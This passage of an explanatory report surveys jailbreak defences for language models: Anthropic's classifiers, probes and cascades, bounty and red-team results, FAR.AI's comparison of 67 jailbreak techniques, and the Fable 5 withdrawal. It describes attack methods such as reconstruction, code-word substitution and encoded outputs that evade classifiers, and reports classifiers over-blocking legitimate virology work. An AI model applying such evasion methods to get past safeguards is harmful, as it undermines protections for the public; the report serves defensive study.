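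One participant seemed to succeed at first, but the cause was a software error. After the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer, the program still delivered up to 128 more tokens.

The researchers then built a version for everyday use, with smaller classifiers and many more rules about harmless content. They tested it on machine-made attacks of kinds left out of the training data, which makes the test harder than one with familiar disguises. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the system, reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is imprecise because it amounts to only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the difference was not statistically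 significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using encodings to get past the output classifier and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

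The demonstration was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. Still, the system had stopped more than 95% of attacks in a fixed test, but it failed against people who could adapt.

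### Two weaknesses

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack found in further testing. Reconstruction attacks spread a harmful request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text and have the model put it back together. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it makes no sense without the prompt.

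Both work because one classifier checks the input and the other checks the output. In the umbrella example, the input classifier checks a prompt that defines a code word, and the output classifier checks advice about umbrellas, so neither has both the code and the message. More training could help the output classifier recognise Base64, which anyone can decode from the text alone, but it could not reveal what "umbrella" means in one particular conversation.

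### Checking the prompt and the answer together

To solve this, Anthropic replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone before Claude starts to answer. As Claude writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far, so the text it checks includes the definition of the code word.

This also helps against reconstruction. A model often assembles the hidden request at the start of its answer, and the result tends to look like the ciphers that the classifier has already learned to block. A request that went undetected in the prompt can therefore still be detected in the answer.

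Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier by letting their existing input classifier read the answer as well, without any special training. This suggests that the extra context caused the improvement, but part of it may come from model size, because the old output classifier was smaller than the model that now judged the answers. The larger model also increased the compute needed to run the system by about 50%.

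### Screening with a cheaper classifier

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade by putting a classifier that uses less compute in front of the original. The first classifier checks every exchange, and the second checks only those the first flags.

Because an alarm only triggers another check, the researchers could set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This sends about 10% of all traffic to the second classifier, which uses more compute.

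The screening classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier. If the second classifier uses 1 unit each time it runs, screening uses 0.33 units on every exchange and the second check adds an average of 0.1, so screening makes up about 77% of the total. Any further savings had to come mainly from reducing the compute used for screening.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the compute used by the more compute-intensive classifier to a third, and the cascade reduced the total by a further factor of about 1.8.

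### Linear probes

To make screening cheaper still, Cunningham and colleagues used numbers that Claude computes anyway. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that works on these lists. It multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

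*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *p*ₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The sum in brackets is the logit. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns it into a number between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50% and a logit of 3 means about 95%.

A probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma as a separate classifier would need about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

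A probe may also have an advantage with disguised text. A separate classifier has to decode a cipher itself, and it is usually smaller than the model it protects. But Claude can only answer a disguised question if it has worked out what the question means, and its activations may reflect that meaning even when the visible text doesn't. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the redesign, adds that these internal signals are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output.

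The published tests don't measure that last claim directly, but they show that a probe makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than using either alone. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

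### Smoothing the probe's scores

A single odd token can produce a very high logit, and in a streamed answer one false alarm is enough to cut the user off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average of the last *M* logits instead of on each one separately:

z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

They set *M* to 16. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all 16 is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the probability is 88%. The probe thus responds to steady evidence of harm rather than isolated spikes. Averaging over much longer stretches made it worse, presumably because the harmless tokens around a short harmful passage then outweigh it.

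In operation, the system uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average. The system stores only one number between tokens, while a true sliding window would have to store the last 16 logits.

Training posed another difficulty. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph, since half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". Li, Sheng and colleagues dealt with this in their Streaming Content Monitor by labelling individual tokens. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position a weight in the training:

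*w*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

The sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and the researchers set τ to 1. A position with an average logit of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. In a harmful exchange, scoring the opening as harmless adds almost no penalty, as long as the probe gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of missed attacks, and the two together worked best.

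### The finished system

The system that Anthropic calls production-grade combines all these parts. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as Claude writes. When the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

For instance, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score.

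Cunningham and colleagues ran a month-long trial of the system on real traffic from December 2025, recording its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the combined score would have led to a refusal in 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the cases the probe flagged. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published system.

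### What the red-teaming found

The researchers paid people to attack four systems, including their own version of the older design with separate input and output classifiers. Each set of testers had eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
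|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production-grade, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turned up at random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is somewhat stronger, since the three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half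 the old rate.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the first published system to 0.05% for the new one. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older design as rebuilt for these tests, and the production-grade system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. These rates include any justified refusals, so they aren't strictly false positive rates.

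The time testers needed follows a similar pattern. Against the system with separate classifiers, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own reports. One jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No tester managed it against the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability in that system took 30 hours to find.

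### Why the four systems are hard to compare

The four campaigns in the table tested different classifiers, but they also used three different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because in earlier tests the strength of the classifiers largely determined the strength of the whole system. But a model that refuses more on its own, or is worse at following a complicated code, would also make its classifiers look better.

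Starting with the two-stage cascade, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and let participants practise on the old ones with the grading criteria. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so replacing four questions could change the results considerably in either direction.

Anthropic also changed the rewards, raising the maximum to $35,000 and paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. Testers may then have spent their time on harder targets and reported fewer intermediate successes. Access also stopped counting against participants' credits. If this led them to send more queries for each idea, the rate per thousand queries would fall even if the classifiers were no stronger.

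The results of a bounty programme depend on who takes part as well as on how strong the system is. No participant found a jailbreak that made the model guarded by the two-stage cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. This group of testers found no universal jailbreak for the production-grade system in the time they had, but one may still exist.

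### What disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a question and encode its answer has less capacity left for the question itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. They tested the attacks on harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

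*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives this kind of loss its name and defines it as the fraction of normal usefulness that a jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The two attacks reduced accuracy by 56% and 34% by this measure. The real loss is larger, because guessing alone gets about 25% on a test with four options. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the accuracy above that level, and the milder one removed about half.

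This loss gives some protection, because an attacker who can't recognise a wrong answer gets unreliable instructions, and errors accumulate over a long series of steps. But the loss differed between the two attacks, so it depends on the method, and an attacker can look for one with a smaller loss. Neither attack used the kind of disguise where a reader needs the prompt to understand the answer, so the figures don't measure the loss from that kind. Replacing a few words with agreed substitutes may well cause very little loss.

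The protection also weakens as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five Claude models and five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the longest reasoning time, lost 7.7%. On all five sets, Opus 4.6 still scored higher when jailbroken than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

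Part of the reason is that stronger models decode better. In a sample of transcripts, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The ability that helps a model work with unusual text therefore also reduces how much its performance drops when text is disguised. Difficult reasoning still suffered more than factual recall. In an early experiment with a longer autonomous task, the average loss in performance was 40%.

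Most attackers who disguise text still face a trade-off between getting past the classifier and keeping the model accurate. Zhu and colleagues ran the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts and checked the results with Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. One elaborate cipher got through in 52% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack avoided the trade-off, passing the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases with an accuracy loss below 5%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe.

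### Wider margins and later checks

Anthropic now accepts more false alarms on its strongest models to reduce the risk from such attacks. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless or borderline material. The company also says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. After Amazon researchers reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine programming work.

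In biology, the margin initially covered almost every question. Blocked requests went to a less capable Claude model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer diversions in its tests. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests but gave no figure for those it missed. Fable 5 still diverted professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

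*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer check in which the model assesses its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude whether the exchange involved a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the conversation is still in the model's working memory. In principle, the check also suits disguised text, since the model that wrote a coded answer should be able to read it.

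On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so a disguise that got past both wouldn't count as a miss. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, given that the production-grade system refuses 0.05% of traffic, but it is workable for choosing which conversations to examine further. The method assesses conversations after the model has answered, so it can expose misuse but can't withhold the text.

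None of these methods helps with text that never reaches a classifier. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its biology classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. As with the 128-token error in the first red-teaming programme, the fault lay in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers, and more accurate classifiers would not have prevented it.

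## How deployed AI models compare in outside tests

Most of the published evidence about Anthropic's classifiers comes from Anthropic, which chose the questions, paid the testers and decided what counted as a jailbreak. Outside testers can run the same attacks on several companies' models and compare the results. They usually test the whole system that customers use, including the filters and the model's own refusals.

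The broadest public comparison comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four developers' flagship models in June and July: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

### A pool of 67 techniques

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They adapted most of them, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate in public. Twenty-three of the 67 are basic ways of presenting a request, 21 are additions that strengthen it, and six are follow-up messages. The other 17 change the form of the text, for example with Base64, look-alike characters or a picture of the words.

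Each attempt combined one basic presentation with any number of additions, at most one change of form and sometimes a follow-up. This allowed more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same pool.

The results cover disguised text, but only one disguise at a time. The researchers excluded combinations because models often can't read text disguised in several ways. They also excluded adaptive attacks, in which a person or program keeps changing an attempt in response to the model's answers. They don't publish separate success rates for the 17 changes of form, so the results don't show how much the disguises contributed to the attacks' success.

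The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for technical details that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands even if the request gave a harmless-sounding reason.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

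1. They tried all 1,500 combinations on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

A language model was used to classify each answer as a successful or failed jailbreak. Measured against human judgments of 600 answers, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the totals for the weaker models are probably too low. Missed successes are less likely to explain a total of zero, because people who read 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

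### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain. The average cost is for the random search.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Average cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

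Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found. Across the domains of the two weaker models, the success rates of the two searches were closely correlated (0.93).

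The researchers ran Grok and Gemini at the highest available level of reasoning but screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium level. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this slight difference in settings should have helped Grok and Gemini. The security company F5 ran its own tests with a similar outcome. Its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) reports that in August, Fable 5 was at the top of F5's security ranking and Grok 4.5 was at the bottom.

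A newer version isn't always safer. FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, and found that ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none in any domain.

Success rates of zero do not rule out jailbreaks within the same pool. If a random sample of 1,000 combinations contains no successes, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

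### What a jailbreak costs

The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but the average can look low because the search found many near-copies of the same one.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable:

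cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-copies

FAR.AI's estimate assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and continues only with those that succeed at least half the time, testing them on 103 requests in all. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Cyberattacks are the cheapest domain for Grok by the simple average, but by this estimate they are the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found anything. The models rank in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

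The researchers give a lower limit of $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol. They give the same limit for every model and domain in which they found nothing, so it reflects the size of the test and can't be used to rank the two strongest models. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

### Which layer stopped the requests

FAR.AI also sent each harmful request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the developer's system rejected it before the model wrote anything. The next table shows the average across the two halves of the test set.

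| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

All four systems rejected most biology requests at this stage, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of them in that domain. Gemini and Grok rejected no requests about cyberattacks or explosives at this stage, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both in those domains. This suggests that a separate filter in front of the model helps, although the researchers couldn't switch the filters off to check.

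Other layers can hold without such a filter. Sol's filter rejected almost none of the plain chemistry requests, yet no combination was universal there either, so the model's own refusals or a later check must have stopped some requests the filter let through. A filter that works only some of the time may add little protection. Grok's filter rejected 39% of the chemistry requests, but chemistry was still the domain with Grok's lowest estimated cost.

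FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how often this protection blocks ordinary users by mistake. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August to reduce false alarms, so the July biology result applies to an earlier version of the system.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its results. The standard requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the pool reliably gets usable help with the weapons or cyberattacks in the test. Fable 5 and Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the standard.

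FAR.AI deliberately set a low standard for passing. It argues that a system that fails could be improved, because other developers already use and have publicly described defences that stop these attacks. A system that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks or to techniques outside the test pool.

To counter disguised text, FAR.AI recommends that developers use filters that can read common encodings, structured data and words in images, and that take earlier messages into account. Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's activations and the reasoning it writes before its answer. That reasoning may show that the model is complying with a harmful request even when the visible answer is in code. They consider text-only filters too easy to evade to be enough on their own.

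### Expert testers at the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to break a system. Its testers can invent new attacks and adapt them as they go, which FAR.AI's fixed combinations don't allow. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

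The effort needed to jailbreak some systems had risen steeply. On one model, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse. On another model, released six months later, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours and worked on 89%. The Institute's figure of a 40-fold increase comes from this comparison.

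The comparison covers only two unnamed models, so it can't show how fast safeguards are improving across the industry. Someone with the right skills could also fit seven hours of work into one day, though the Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

Protection varied nearly as much within a single system. On one model, finding a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. Some filters cover only one kind of misuse, and the Institute adds that a domain with few harmless uses is easier to defend without getting in the way of ordinary users. FAR.AI also found that Grok and Gemini were much better defended in biology than in the other areas tested.

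Models whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect. In the Institute's example, a universal jailbreak for one such model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended model hosted by its developer. Anyone running a downloaded model can remove its filters, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on a test of advanced science with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The Institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the work developers put into them. Greater capability can also help an attacker, who may converse with the model in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't decode.

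Researchers at the Institute reported in February 2026 that their automated testing had also defeated leading developers' classifiers.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros for Fable 5 and Sol, because the Institute's report predates both models and its testers could keep changing their approach until something worked. A system that resists 1,500 prepared combinations may still fail against an expert who works on it for a day.

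### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, internal and outside testers, including the AI Security Institute and the US government, spent thousands of hours red-teaming it. None had found a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards by then, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

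Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

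The order followed the report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore regarded the jailbreak as minor, because it gave access only to routine defensive work that the filter blocked as a precaution.

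This is Anthropic's own assessment, made while it was trying to get the order lifted. Its two statements don't mention encoded or disguised text, so the case is evidence more about which requests a classifier blocks than about how well it interprets disguised text.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

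Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to make such cases easier to judge. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak rates low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same work, as Anthropic found here.

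### Blocking one known technique

Anthropic already knew the technique when it trained the classifier to block it, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one. The tests of Baszta's canonicalizer had the same limit because its developers produced the disguises themselves.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much they differed. Blocking 99% of near-identical prompts would be much easier than blocking 99% of the variations skilled people write once they know the original no longer works. The repair is still useful because it stops others from copying the reported method and forces an attacker to find a new one.

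Tests give better evidence when the testers choose their own attacks after the repair. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after its return, and found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The test went far beyond the Amazon technique, but it drew on known kinds of attack and counted a jailbreak only if it worked on three-quarters of a domain's requests, so it could have missed a narrow weakness like the one Amazon reported. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and found them extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic gives no figures.

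### The position in December 2026

The July ranking may not hold for newer versions, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a new version is as secure, or as insecure, as the last. Grok 4.5 entered F5's ranking at the bottom, but Grok 4.7 High is third for security in a later, undated snapshot of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5's tests differ from FAR.AI's, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would meet the Minimal Standard.

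Anthropic's model withstood everything in FAR.AI's test, but the company later paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

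Anthropic could have reached this decision even if the classifiers were no worse than in July. A more capable model can give more dangerous help when a jailbreak succeeds, so a failure rate that was acceptable for Fable 5 may be too high for its successors. Such a model may also read and write codes that its filters can't decode, as the AI Security Institute warned. In the remarks Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't say which of these concerns mattered most to Anthropic or what standard the classifiers have to meet.

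Outsiders may soon be able to examine Anthropic's systems more closely. According to Johnson, the company has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them access to its models similar to what employees have. FAR.AI had only the public interface, so it could see that an attack had failed but often not which layer had stopped it.
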